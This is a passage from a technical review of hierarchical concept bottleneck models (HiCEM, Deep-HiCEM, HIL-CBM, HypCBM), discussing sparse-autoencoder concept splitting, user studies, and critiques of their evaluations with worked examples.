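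| Question | What participants judged | Yes | They are the same | No | Not sure | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an example of the parent? | Discovered sub-concepts | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% | 398 |
| Is it an example of the parent? | Random words | 3.8% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 4.7% | 424 |
| Does this image show it? | Labelled images | 54.8% | – | 38.7% | 6.5% | 445 |
| Does this image show it? | Random images | 0.9% | – | 97.9% | 1.2% | 433 |

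Hill and colleagues report that participants found the names related to their parent concepts 67.9% of the time. This figure combines "yes" answers with "they are the same". A sub-concept that means the same as its parent adds no detail, so the share of "yes" answers alone, 60.6%, is the better measure of successful splitting.

Some of the "no" answers may also be too harsh, because the question works better for kinds of things than for colours, parts or settings. "Yellow" isn't an example of a vehicle, but "yellow vehicle" could be a useful sub-concept.

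The differences from the random words and images are statistically significant (chi-square test, p < 0.01). The test assumes that answers are independent, but each person gave 85 on average, and several answers may concern the same sub-concept. The differences are too large to be explained by this lack of independence, but the percentages are less certain than they would be with about 400 independent answers.

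It's also unclear how typical the tested sub-concepts are. Splitting just the "present" sets of all 55 concepts, at 12,288 features per set, would produce about 676,000 features. The study can have covered only a tiny fraction of these, and Hill and colleagues don't explain how they selected the ones they tested. If they chose the clearest ones, an average feature would do worse.

### Comparing with the parent concept

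Random words and images are weak baselines, because most English words are not examples of vehicles and most ImageNet images don't show any given kind of vehicle. Suppose 5% of the images show vehicles, and half of those show cars. A feature that picks vehicle images at random is named "cars". Cars are an example of the parent concept, vehicles, and the name fits 50% of the feature's images but only 2.5% of random images. The feature would look successful on both questions without separating cars from other vehicles.

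A stricter comparison would use random images of the same parent concept. In the example, the name "cars" would fit 50% of those images too, which would show that the feature did not correspond to a sub-concept.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the real sub-concepts would do on this test. If each named thing appears only in images of its parent, and a typical parent covers 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, names that fit 0.9% of all images would fit about 18% of the parent's images. The measured 54.8% is three times as high, so the features would contain real detail. But if a typical parent covered only 16 or 17 classes, the names would fit about 55% of its images anyway, and the study would provide no evidence of finer concepts.

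Hill and colleagues don't report how many classes each parent covers, and the 0.9% comes from only four "yes" answers. The sub-concepts probably refine the broader parents, but the study can't confirm this.

WordNet could provide a better test without any participants. It contains many intermediate categories, such as "ship", between "vehicle" and the individual classes, and the procedure that produced the coarse labels would work for these too. Hill and colleagues could then score a "ships" feature on every image of a vehicle. This wouldn't work for colours or settings, which WordNet doesn't assign to classes.

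Such a test would also reveal which images a feature misses. The user study asked only about images that already had the label, so a feature that found one ship in ten could still get a perfect score. Asking people about unlabelled images is expensive because most of them don't show the named thing. *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost of similar studies, in which people judge the names of individual units in image networks. Choosing images and combining ratings more efficiently cut the cost of a study from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per name. Automatic ratings by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had an error only about 15% higher than the human study's.

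### How many concepts people can check

Even if people recognise every sub-concept, a longer list may be harder to use. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten photographs and marked which concepts from a list were present. A set of explanations converted these answers into a score for each of four scene types, and the participant guessed which type the model had predicted. One group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

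| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took longer and overlooked more as the list of concepts grew, and the extra concepts didn't help them predict the model's answer. When they could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, only 6% preferred the one with 64, even though longer explanations matched the model more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

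The HiCEM for PseudoKitchens reaches that limit, with 20 parent concepts and up to 12 sub-concepts. On ImageNet, the 55 parent concepts alone exceed it. But a concept bottleneck model has already predicted the concepts, so its user can check the list instead of filling it in from scratch. This may be easier than the task Ramaswamy and colleagues gave their participants.

A hierarchy could also make a long list more manageable. An interface could show the 20 parent concepts of a kitchen scene and list the five fruits only when someone selects "contains fruit". Hill and colleagues suggest a future user study to test whether more detailed corrections would reduce users' cognitive load, the mental effort of using the model.

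### Whether concepts help people decide

Like many user studies of concepts, the ImageNet study measured whether people recognise the concepts, not whether the concepts help them make better decisions. In *Concepts from Representations*, volunteers similarly rated whether the concepts were visible, described the image faithfully and had a clear causal link to the prediction. They saw only images that the model had classified correctly, so they could not use the concepts to catch a mistake.

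A more demanding test is whether people can predict the model's answers. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a method that finds concepts in text without concept labels. With its explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's answer 98% of the time on one text task and 87% on another, compared with 83% and 78% with an earlier method's explanations. Discovered concepts can therefore help people understand a model, although being able to predict its answer doesn't mean knowing whether the answer is right.

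In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct a model's concepts during a task. In their first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, using a model that had 22 clinical concepts and was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants made 93 corrections in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who made corrections diagnosed 79% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for those who made none. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

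In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some groups had an accurate model and others a less accurate one. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with the accurate model and from 78% to 81% with the less accurate one. The overall improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Of the 52 players who could correct the concepts, only 23 did so, and they did not play significantly better than the rest.

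Corrections often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. Furby and colleagues think this is because the models weigh the concepts differently from people. People who corrected an image changed only two or three of its concepts on average, and these may not have been the ones that most affected the model's answer.

This limits what the HiCEM experiments show about human users. The simulated expert used the true labels and corrected many concepts, whereas a person who makes two or three corrections, some of them wrong, might gain much less.

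Bogani and colleagues criticise the Blackjack study for having only 13 people per group and for using sliders to correct yes-or-no concepts. In their larger study of possibly fraudulent emails, seeing the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw both its answer and the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). They found no significant difference of this kind in their sparrow study.

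People who corrected concepts also trusted the model less, but on only one of eight questions about trust. Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, they agreed less strongly in both studies that the system could outperform a novice. This difference appeared only after Bogani and colleagues excluded everyone who had never made a correction. Slightly lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong on two items in ten.

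Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective and easy to understand as possible, and warn that frequent errors in detecting them may make people ignore good predictions. For the sparrow study, they chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. The ImageNet sub-concepts fall far short of this standard, since participants said that 39% of the labelled images did not show the named sub-concept. A HiCEM that displayed these names could appear wrong even when its sub-concepts were sound, and a person who "corrected" them would make its predictions worse.

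## Extending the hierarchy to more than two levels

Concept Splitting can find both "apples" and "red apples" under "contains fruit", but it puts them at the same level, and a HiCEM cannot represent a sub-concept of a sub-concept. In March 2026, Hill and colleagues extended both in *Digging Deeper*. Multi-Level Concept Splitting searches a CEM's embeddings for sub-concepts and for finer concepts within each of them. It still needs human labels only for the parent concepts. A new model, Deep-HiCEM, then learns the resulting tree.

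### From fruit to apples to red apples

The new search replaces Concept Splitting's sparse autoencoder with a hierarchical one, which has a top dictionary and a separate sub-dictionary for each top feature. For example, on the vectors of scenes with fruit, one top feature might respond to apples, and an entry in its sub-dictionary might respond to red apples.

The autoencoder first computes an activation *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> for every top feature and keeps the *k* largest. Each top feature ℓ that remains active has its own sub-encoder, which reads the same vector **e** again and keeps the *k*<sub>*s*</sub> largest activations *g*<sub>ℓ*s*</sub> in its sub-dictionary. Leaving out constants, the rebuilt vector is

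$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_{\ell \in A} \Big( f_\ell\, \mathbf{d}_\ell + \sum_{s \in A_\ell} g_{\ell s}\, \mathbf{d}_{\ell s} \Big)$$

Here *A* is the set of active top features, *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the set of active sub-features of ℓ, and each **d** is a dictionary entry. Training minimises the squared difference between **e** and the rebuilt vector.

In this invented example, the entry for apples is (1, 0), the one for red apples (0, 1) and the one for green apples (0, −1):

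| Scene | Apples | Red apples | Green apples | Contribution to the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | (2.0, 0.5) |
| Green apple | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | (2.0, −0.5) |
| Red pear | 0 | Off | Off | (0, 0) |

The apple feature represents what the first two scenes have in common, and the sub-features represent how they differ. A red pear might resemble a red apple in the second number, but the red-apple sub-feature can't contribute while the apple feature is inactive. A scene labelled "red apples" is therefore always labelled "apples" too. Errors also pass down the tree, so if the apple feature fails to activate for a half-hidden red apple, the scene gets neither label.

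### The design it builds on

The hierarchical autoencoder follows a design by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, who developed it for language models. They started from an earlier finding by Park and colleagues that a language model represents "corgi" roughly as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The second vectors for all the breeds lie in a space with few dimensions. The autoencoder copies this arrangement:

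$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in A} \Big( z_j\, \mathbf{d}_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\, \mathbf{x}\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the general concept. To compute the second, Π<sup>down</sup> reduces the input to four or eight numbers, a small autoencoder selects exactly one sub-feature, and Π<sup>up</sup> maps the result back to the full space. One sub-feature is enough if the alternatives are mutually exclusive, as breeds are for a pedigree dog.

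Muchane and colleagues trained this autoencoder on a billion vectors from the language model Gemma 2-2B, taken while it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The autoencoder rebuilt the vectors better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same number of top features, with little extra computation. It also showed less absorption on a test that uses the first letters of words.

Its features also varied less between languages. For the same sentences in English and French, the researchers listed the eight strongest features at the last word in each language and counted those that appeared in only one list. The average was 8.4 out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

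The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. A "marriage" feature had sub-features for engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" feature had one for Stanford. These groupings are sensible, although divorce and Stanford are not kinds of their parent concepts. Muchane and colleagues still found some features hard to interpret. In a side experiment on Gemma's vectors for single words, the features had no coherent meaning unless the researchers first rescaled the space, which suggests the method depends on how the vectors are arranged.

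Hill and colleagues changed several parts of the design:

| | Muchane and colleagues | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Internal vectors of a language model | Concept embeddings of 16 numbers |
| Training vectors | 1 billion | At most 10,000 |
| Sub-features per top feature | 16 or 64 | 512 |
| Active sub-features per active top feature | 1 | 16 |
| Input to each sub-dictionary | 4 or 8 numbers computed from the vector | The whole embedding |
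| Extra penalty if the top features alone rebuild the vector badly | Yes | No |

Muchane and colleagues added the extra penalty so that top features would be meaningful themselves and not just switch on their sub-dictionaries. Without it, an "apples" feature could activate its 512 sub-features while itself contributing almost nothing to the rebuilt vector. Hill and colleagues report no experiment that tests the effect of these changes.

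### Active together but unrelated

The gate guarantees that a sub-feature is active only when its parent feature is. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that this is necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful hierarchy. In an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 Small, they found a feature for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", and three other features that were active only alongside it. Two of these covered more specific expressions of time, but the third responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which also weakly activated the time feature. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all words, so most other features could be mistaken for its children.

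Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. The dictionary entries of both parent and child must point in the direction that represents the child concept, which the researchers find with a linear probe. They encourage this in training by requiring the top level to rebuild the input alone, then the top two levels together, and so on. Their autoencoder learned many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than earlier autoencoders did, though some of its pairs still failed the second.

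The autoencoder in *Digging Deeper* has the gate but not this training penalty, so a sub-feature of "apples" might respond to a wooden worktop rather than a kind of apple.

Grandien and colleagues also treat joint activation as only one of several requirements. For example, they expect a child to be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent to resemble each other. They applied such tests to autoencoders trained on image vectors, including some that impose a hierarchy during training, and concluded that good hierarchical structure remains hard to achieve.

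The gate rules out one form of absorption, since the apple feature must be active whenever its own red-apple sub-feature is. But the top dictionary can still learn a separate feature for red apples, and the apple feature could then be inactive on them, as in ordinary Concept Splitting.

### Two million candidates

Hill and colleagues use 4,096 top features with 512 sub-features each, which gives 2,097,152 sub-features for every set of embeddings, about 170 times as many features as Concept Splitting had. The calculations below use their settings but are not published results.

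Each sub-feature has 16 encoder weights and 16 decoder weights, so the sub-features have about 67 million weights in total. The training data for one parent concept contains at most 10,000 embeddings of 16 numbers each, or 160,000 numbers. Up to 32 top features and 512 sub-features can be active for a single embedding, so sparsity restricts the autoencoder even less than before.

In the kitchen dataset made for these experiments, five of the 12 recipes contain fruit, so about 4,200 of the 10,000 training scenes contain it. If each of these scenes activates 512 sub-features, each of the two million sub-features is active on an average of one scene, so most of them can't represent a recurring concept that a person would recognise.

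The tree makes it easier to choose a feature using only a few labels. Suppose a person labels 100 scenes, half of which contain red apples. The best of two million useless features would reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.75 on this sample by chance. If the person first chooses an apple feature from the top dictionary and then searches only its 512 sub-features, the best useless one would reach about 0.65, so a good feature is easier to recognize. This works only if a single top feature covers apples. If the autoencoder has split apples across several top features, the right sub-feature may belong to one the person didn't choose.

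Hill and colleagues match features to the concept bank as before, but instead of choosing in two steps, they score each top feature by averaging its own ROC-AUC with those of its matched sub-features. Suppose one feature scores 0.90 for apples and its sub-features average 0.65 for five kinds of apple, while another scores 0.80 and its sub-features average 0.75. If all six scores count equally, the overall averages are 0.69 and 0.76, so the second feature is chosen although it detects apples less well. The labels for kinds of apple therefore affect which feature is chosen to represent "apples".

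The autoencoder could in principle have more levels, but Hill and colleagues stopped at two discovered levels to keep the evaluation simple. A third level with 512 entries per sub-feature would raise the number of candidates to more than a billion.

### How a Deep-HiCEM builds its concepts

A Deep-HiCEM could have kept the formulas of the two-level model and repeated them at each level, but Hill and colleagues changed two of them. In a HiCEM, the probability of fruit comes from the highest scores among its sub-concepts. A Deep-HiCEM computes it directly from the parent's two preliminary vectors, **u**⁺ and **u**⁻, much as an ordinary CEM does:

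$$p = s\big([\mathbf{u}^+, \mathbf{u}^-]\big)$$

The model builds a sub-concept such as "apples" the same way as a parent, except that the sub-concept's layers take the preliminary fruit vector **u**⁺ as input instead of the backbone's output. "Apples" therefore has its own "present" vector, "absent" vector and probability, and can have sub-concepts too.

The second change concerns how sub-concepts form the parent's "present" vector. A HiCEM adds up their vectors, each multiplied by its probability. A Deep-HiCEM joins the mixed vectors **c**<sub>1</sub> to **c**<sub>*n*</sub> end to end and passes them through a single layer *C*, the embedding compressor:

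$$\mathbf{c}^+ = C\big([\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_n]\big)$$

If each vector has 16 numbers, the vectors for five kinds of apple contain 80 numbers in total. One compressor reduces these to a 16-number "present" vector for apples. The mixed vectors for apples and the other four fruits also contain 80 numbers in total, and a second compressor reduces these to the "present" vector for fruit. The label predictor still receives only 16 numbers for fruit, no matter how deep the tree is.

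These changes remove several of the assumptions in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*:

| Situation | HiCEM | Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|
| The only fruit is a pineapple, which has no sub-concept | Fruit can't exceed 0.5 unless a listed fruit gets a false score | Fruit can approach 1 |
| A person marks fruit as present while every sub-concept is near 0 | The fruit vector is usually close to zero | The fruit vector draws on the "absent" vectors of the sub-concepts |
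| A person marks apples as absent | The probability of fruit can fall | The probability of fruit stays the same |
| Apples have a probability of 0.8 | Fruit is at least 0.4 | Fruit can have any probability |

The last row shows a disadvantage of a Deep-HiCEM. Like a flat model, it can give apples a probability of 0.8 and fruit a probability of 0.1, and only the training labels discourage this. As in a HiCEM, the low fruit probability would at least reduce the influence of apples on the answer.

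Joining the vectors also gives each fruit its own weights in the compressor. An apple and a pear can then have opposite effects on a recipe's score even if their vectors are similar, which a HiCEM doesn't allow. Each fruit keeps its place in the joined vector, so the architecture can represent several at once. Hill and colleagues don't specify whether marking pears as present still switches off apples, as it does in a HiCEM.

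### Kitchens with several kinds of apple

Only one dataset, PseudoKitchens-2, has labels for testing the third level. It adapts the rendered kitchens so that apples and potatoes come in five variants each and peppers in three. The coarse training labels are unchanged, and the concept bank now holds the 13 variants as well as the individual ingredients.

For the other four datasets, Hill and colleagues could score only the second level. The table compares the two models:

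| Dataset | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, HiCEM | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, Deep-HiCEM | Task accuracy, HiCEM | Task accuracy, Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.93 | 0.94 | 92% | 92% |
| SHAPES | 0.93 | 0.93 | 87% | 87% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 74% | 73% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 98% | 97% |
| PseudoKitchens-2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 57% | 58% |

The decline on the animals is larger than the variation between random seeds, which was about 0.01. The Deep-HiCEM differs from the HiCEM in both its architecture and the autoencoder that produced its labels, so these results can't show which difference caused the decline. One possible reason is that the new top dictionary has only a third as many features to choose from.

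The extra level didn't noticeably change task accuracy on the kitchens either, since the HiCEM's result varied by 3 points between seeds. The CBM got 60% of the recipes right, slightly more than any of the models with embeddings. The two hierarchical models detected the provided concepts equally well, each with a ROC-AUC of 0.91.

The Deep-HiCEM's average ROC-AUC for the variants was 0.79. This average covers only the variants that had a match, which Hill and colleagues describe as "the majority" of those in the bank. They didn't train a Deep-HiCEM without discovered labels as a control, so this figure has no measured baseline.

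We can calculate a rough baseline from the recipes, as for the original kitchens, if we also assume that each scene with apples shows one variant. A model that detected apples, potatoes and peppers perfectly but couldn't tell their variants apart would score about 0.90 on the variants. If its ROC-AUC for the three ingredients were 0.80, it would score about 0.74 on the variants, and the measured 0.79 would be a modest sign that the actual model distinguishes them. If the ROC-AUC for the ingredients were 0.86, detecting them alone would produce the 0.79. The published averages don't include separate scores for these three ingredients.

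Some of the variants can also be inferred from the recipe. Apple crumble always uses the third kind of apple, and the salad always uses one of the other four. Chips and salad likewise use different potatoes. A CEM learns to predict the recipe, so its embeddings could separate the third apple from the others without encoding how apples look. Telling the four salad apples apart would be a better test, because no recipe distinguishes them.

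### Corrections that lower accuracy

Correcting the discovered concepts usually raised the Deep-HiCEM's task accuracy, but some corrections had no effect and others lowered it, particularly on PseudoKitchens-2. The decreases in the two-level experiments had been very slight. Hill and colleagues tentatively attribute the decreases to errors or biases in the discovered labels and call for further investigation. Correcting the provided concepts worked as well as it did in a HiCEM.

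Their explanation is plausible. For example, if the feature matched to the third kind of apple is active mainly on crumbles, marking this apple as present in a smoothie would insert a vector that fits crumbles.

Accurate labels might have the same effect, though. Under the assumptions used for the baseline, about four in five scenes with the third apple are crumbles, so the apple is evidence for a crumble. Confirming it in a smoothie could push the model towards the wrong recipe unless the other ingredients outweigh it.

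PseudoKitchens-2 contains the true labels for ingredients and variants, and training a Deep-HiCEM on them would help separate the two explanations. If the same corrections still lowered accuracy, errors in the discovered labels could not be the only cause.

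## Other ways to give a concept model a hierarchy

Concept Splitting searches the vectors of a trained model for sub-concepts, so it depends on what those vectors contain. Other methods take their hierarchy from other sources, such as the broader categories of the classes, the training of a vision-language model or a decision tree. Most need no concept labels on individual images. A language model usually generates the concepts, and CLIP or a similar network scores how well they match each image.

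"Hierarchy" covers several relations in this work. A bird species has attributes, the category "dog" includes the class "Tibetan mastiff", and the concept "building" includes the concept "school". Concept Splitting is used to find relations of the third kind, where both are concepts.

### Whole images and patches

CLIP was trained to match text to whole pictures, which makes small details hard to check. A high score for "tusks" on a picture of an elephant may reflect the elephant and not the tusks. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024) therefore divide each image into 16 patches. Their model scores coarse concepts on the whole image and fine concepts on every patch.

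In the experiments, the coarse concepts are class names, such as "arctic fox", and the fine concepts are attributes. For ImageNet, the attributes come from a list written by a language model, with 20 per class. For birds and scenes, they come from the datasets. Individual images don't need concept labels, but someone has to know in advance which attributes belong to which class.

Each concept has a switch, and a small layer computes the probability that it is on from CLIP's vector for the image or patch. Let **z**<sub>*H*</sub> hold the switches for the class names, and **z**<sub>*L*</sub> the switches for the attributes on one patch. A fixed table *B* contains a 1 wherever a class has an attribute. The model combines them as

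$$\mathbf{z} \;\propto\; (B\,\mathbf{z}_H)\cdot\mathbf{z}_L$$

where the dot multiplies entry by entry. An attribute counts on a patch only if its own switch is on and at least one active class has it. If "arctic fox" and "polar bear" are the only active classes, "white fur" can count but "orange beak" can't. A linear layer then scores the classes from the remaining attributes, and the model keeps each class's highest score over all patches. The whole-image level makes its own prediction from the class names.

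To measure the effect of the link, Panousis and colleagues compared the two levels with versions that work alone, all with the same version of CLIP:

| Dataset | Whole image alone | Whole image, linked | Patches alone | Patches, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 78.9% | 79.5% | 59.6% | 73.2% |
| SUN (scenes) | 64.6% | 64.0% | 42.3% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.4% | 58.2% | 78.5% |

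The link raises patch-level accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points and hardly affects whole-image accuracy. But it also passes information from the whole image to the patches, because the active class names already narrow down the answer. So the improvement doesn't show that the model detects details in the patches better.

A more direct test compares the attributes the model activates with those that people recorded, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If a bird has 30 recorded attributes and the model activates 30, 9 of them correctly, the index is 9/51, or about 0.18. The index ignores the many attributes absent from both lists, which would make plain accuracy look high.

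On individual bird photographs, the index was 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a model that scores all attributes on the whole image. When measured against the attributes of each species, it was 0.33, compared with 0.17. Some of this second improvement is built in, because the table *B* for birds summarises the same attributes by species. On scenes, where the datasets also supply the table, the index rose by only 0.01 to 0.02.

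The class names are also weak explanations, such as "it resembles an arctic fox" for a picture of an arctic fox. Some of the ImageNet attributes are not visible in any patch, including "good companion dog" and an average lifespan for the Sussex spaniel.

Panousis and colleagues do not report testing corrections. A person could switch off a class name, which would disable every attribute that no other active class has. For a typical bird photograph, though, about half of the 200 species names are active, so most attributes would probably stay available.

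### Classes and their broader categories

Both levels of the coarse-to-fine model predict the same classes. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead predict classes at two levels of detail. Their model, HIL-CBM, uses general concepts to predict a broad category such as "dog" and specific concepts to predict an exact class such as "Tibetan mastiff".

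The language model GPT-4 groups the classes into categories, unless the dataset already has them. It sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 categories and the 200 bird species into 70. GPT-4 also lists typical features for each category. Xie and colleagues stop at two levels because broader categories such as "animal" lead to concepts like "breathes", which are hard to see in a picture.

Each level then works like a label-free concept bottleneck model, with its own concepts and its own sparse linear layer. Two additional penalties connect the levels. One compares heat maps of the image regions that influence the concepts, so that the general and specific concepts respond to the same part of the picture. The other is meant to prevent contradictory answers, such as "golden retriever" with "cat". It puts the scores for all classes and categories through a single softmax and, apart from constants,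 equals

$$-\ln p_{\text{true class}} - \ln p_{\text{true category}}$$

This penalty depends only on the probabilities of the two correct labels. If the model mistakes a Tibetan mastiff for a Siamese cat, the penalty is the same whether it predicts the category "cat" or "bird", as long as the correct labels have the same probabilities. The penalty can reduce contradictions only indirectly, by making both predictions more accurate.

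The results fit this reading. On ImageNet, the predicted class belonged to the predicted category for 84.4% of the images, up from 80.8% without the penalty, so the two predictions were still inconsistent for about one image in six. The predicted category was correct for 81.5% of the images, but the predicted class belonged to the true category for 87.8%. Looking up the category of the predicted class would therefore be more accurate than predicting the category from general concepts.

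HIL-CBM classified 75.5% of the ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.0% for a label-free model on the same backbone. The label-free model reached only 72.1% when given as many concepts as HIL-CBM's two levels combined, so the number of concepts doesn't explain the difference. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the hierarchy.

But two unconnected levels, without either penalty, also reached just 72.0%. The improvement comes from the penalties and from the extra training stage that applies the second penalty. That stage retrains the non-zero weights of the model's linear layers, and its published formula drops the term that keeps those weights small. Such retraining might raise accuracy even in a flat model, so a label-free model with the same extra stage would be a better control.

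In a user study, 50 people recruited online rated explanations for 35 ImageNet pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. For helping people understand the classification, the explanations from HIL-CBM scored 3.39 and those from the label-free model scored 2.85. About 51% of the ratings for HIL-CBM were "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 34% for the label-free model. People evidently preferred HIL-CBM's explanations, but the study didn't test whether they could use them to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes.

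Xie and colleagues give two examples of corrections. In one, a person changes the weights of the concept "a bell" so that the model predicts "bell tower" instead of "church". In the other, a person corrects the broad category, and the model then considers only the classes within it. These corrections work at both levels of the answer, but they change a label or a weight, not a detected concept. The general and specific concepts form two separate flat lists, so correcting "has fur" would not affect "has black fur". Xie and colleagues say the benefit of such corrections is hard to measure and give no figures for it.

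### Concepts as nested cones

Some vision-language models place concepts in hyperbolic space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. Volume in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much like the number of branches in a tree grows with distance from the root. Ordinary space has too little room for so many branches, because the volume of a ball grows only as a power of its radius.

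In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) build a concept model called HypCBM on one of these networks, HyCoCLIP. They keep the network fixed and take the concepts from lists generated by a language model, so they only have to train a sparse linear layer on the task labels. The hierarchy comes from the concepts' positions in the hyperbolic space.

Each concept **c** has a cone that opens away from the centre. Half the angle of the cone is

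$$\omega(\mathbf{c}) = \arcsin\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

where *K* is 0.04, κ is the strength of the curvature, here 0.1, and ‖**c**‖ grows with distance from the centre. A general concept has a wide cone and a specific one a narrow cone. Let φ be the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image. The concept's activation is

$$a = \max\!\Big(0,\; \eta - \frac{\varphi}{\omega(\mathbf{c})}\Big)$$

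With η = 1, a concept is active only if the image lies inside its cone. Larger values also admit images somewhat outside it. This example uses η = 1.5 and invented positions:

| Concept | ‖**c**‖ | ω | φ | φ/ω | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.3 | 57° | 40° | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Apples | 0.5 | 30° | 36° | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| Pears | 0.5 | 30° | 50° | 1.65 | 0 |

If "apples" lies inside the cone of "fruit", its whole cone does too. An image inside the apple cone is also inside the fruit cone, so at η = 1 the model can't detect apples without also detecting fruit. Uyterlinde and colleagues therefore describe the activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". But they test consistency with η between 1.2 and 1.5, where images outside a cone can activate its concept, so the guarantee no longer holds. The network may also have failed to place a concept inside its parent's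 cone.

### Measuring whether parents accompany their children

To measure how often the hierarchy holds, Uyterlinde and colleagues count the cases in which a child concept is active without its parent:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases with the child active and the parent inactive}}{\text{cases with the child active}}$$

If "school" is active on 50 images and "building" is also active on 42 of them, the pair's consistency is 0.84. The published scores combine many pairs of concepts whose relation appears in WordNet.

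A model that activates every concept on every image would score 1. Even if parents and children were active independently, parents active on 60% of the images would give a score of about 0.6. Uyterlinde and colleagues therefore set the models they compare to activate the same number of concepts on average. The measure also does not check whether the detections are right, so detecting "school" and "building" together counts as consistent even on a picture of a forest.

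On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, they measured these scores for 1,503 pairs:

| η | Label-free model on CLIP | Label-free model on HyCoCLIP | HypCBM on HyCoCLIP | Label-free model on hierarchy-aware CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The paper's main comparison is 0.84 against 0.63, but those two models have different backbones. On the same backbone, the scores are 0.84 with cones and 0.44 without, so cones clearly improve consistency. However, 0.44 may be an unusually weak baseline, because the label-free model uses only the angle between two vectors and ignores the distance from the centre, which HyCoCLIP uses to encode how general a concept is.

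The last column shows results for a version of CLIP that learned hierarchies in ordinary space. It scores higher than HypCBM at two of the four settings, as it also does on ImageNet. This shows that a model can reach similar consistency without hyperbolic space, but not which geometry is better, because the CLIP model had about 20 times as much training data.

All the scores fall sharply when fewer concepts are active. When HypCBM detects a child concept at η = 1.2, it fails to detect the parent 83% of the time, which breaks the hierarchy.

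The cones also help with classification when explanations have to be short. With an average of ten concepts per class on the HyCoCLIP backbone, HypCBM classified 54.4% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 34.6% for the label-free model. Without a limit on the number of concepts, the figures were 72.2% and 69.5%. The method seems less suited to birds because, as Uyterlinde and colleagues point out, species differ in local details such as a spotted wing rather than in kinds of things.

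### Suppressing a whole branch

When a person suppresses a concept in HypCBM, the model also suppresses the concepts in its cone, so removing "animal" also removes "dog". The rule's tolerance, which Uyterlinde and colleagues fitted to about 10,000 pairs from WordNet, is greater around specific concepts than around general ones. The rule only works downwards, so raising "dog" doesn't raise "animal". In a HiCEM, by contrast, marking a sub-concept as present also marks its parent as present.

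Uyterlinde and colleagues tested this on images that the model had misclassified. A simulated expert suppressed a concept that contributed strongly to the wrong answer but was absent from the image. This corrected the answer for 19% more images than in the label-free model. Suppressing random concepts had almost no effect.

One correction in HypCBM can remove several concepts, which may explain part of its advantage. Uyterlinde and colleagues tried to test this by using WordNet to spread corrections in the label-free model, and found no benefit. But only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet, and none of the concepts that mattered most had children there, so corrections had almost nowhere to spread. A stronger control would give the label-free model the concept groups that HypCBM finds with its cones.

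### Recovering a path of concepts

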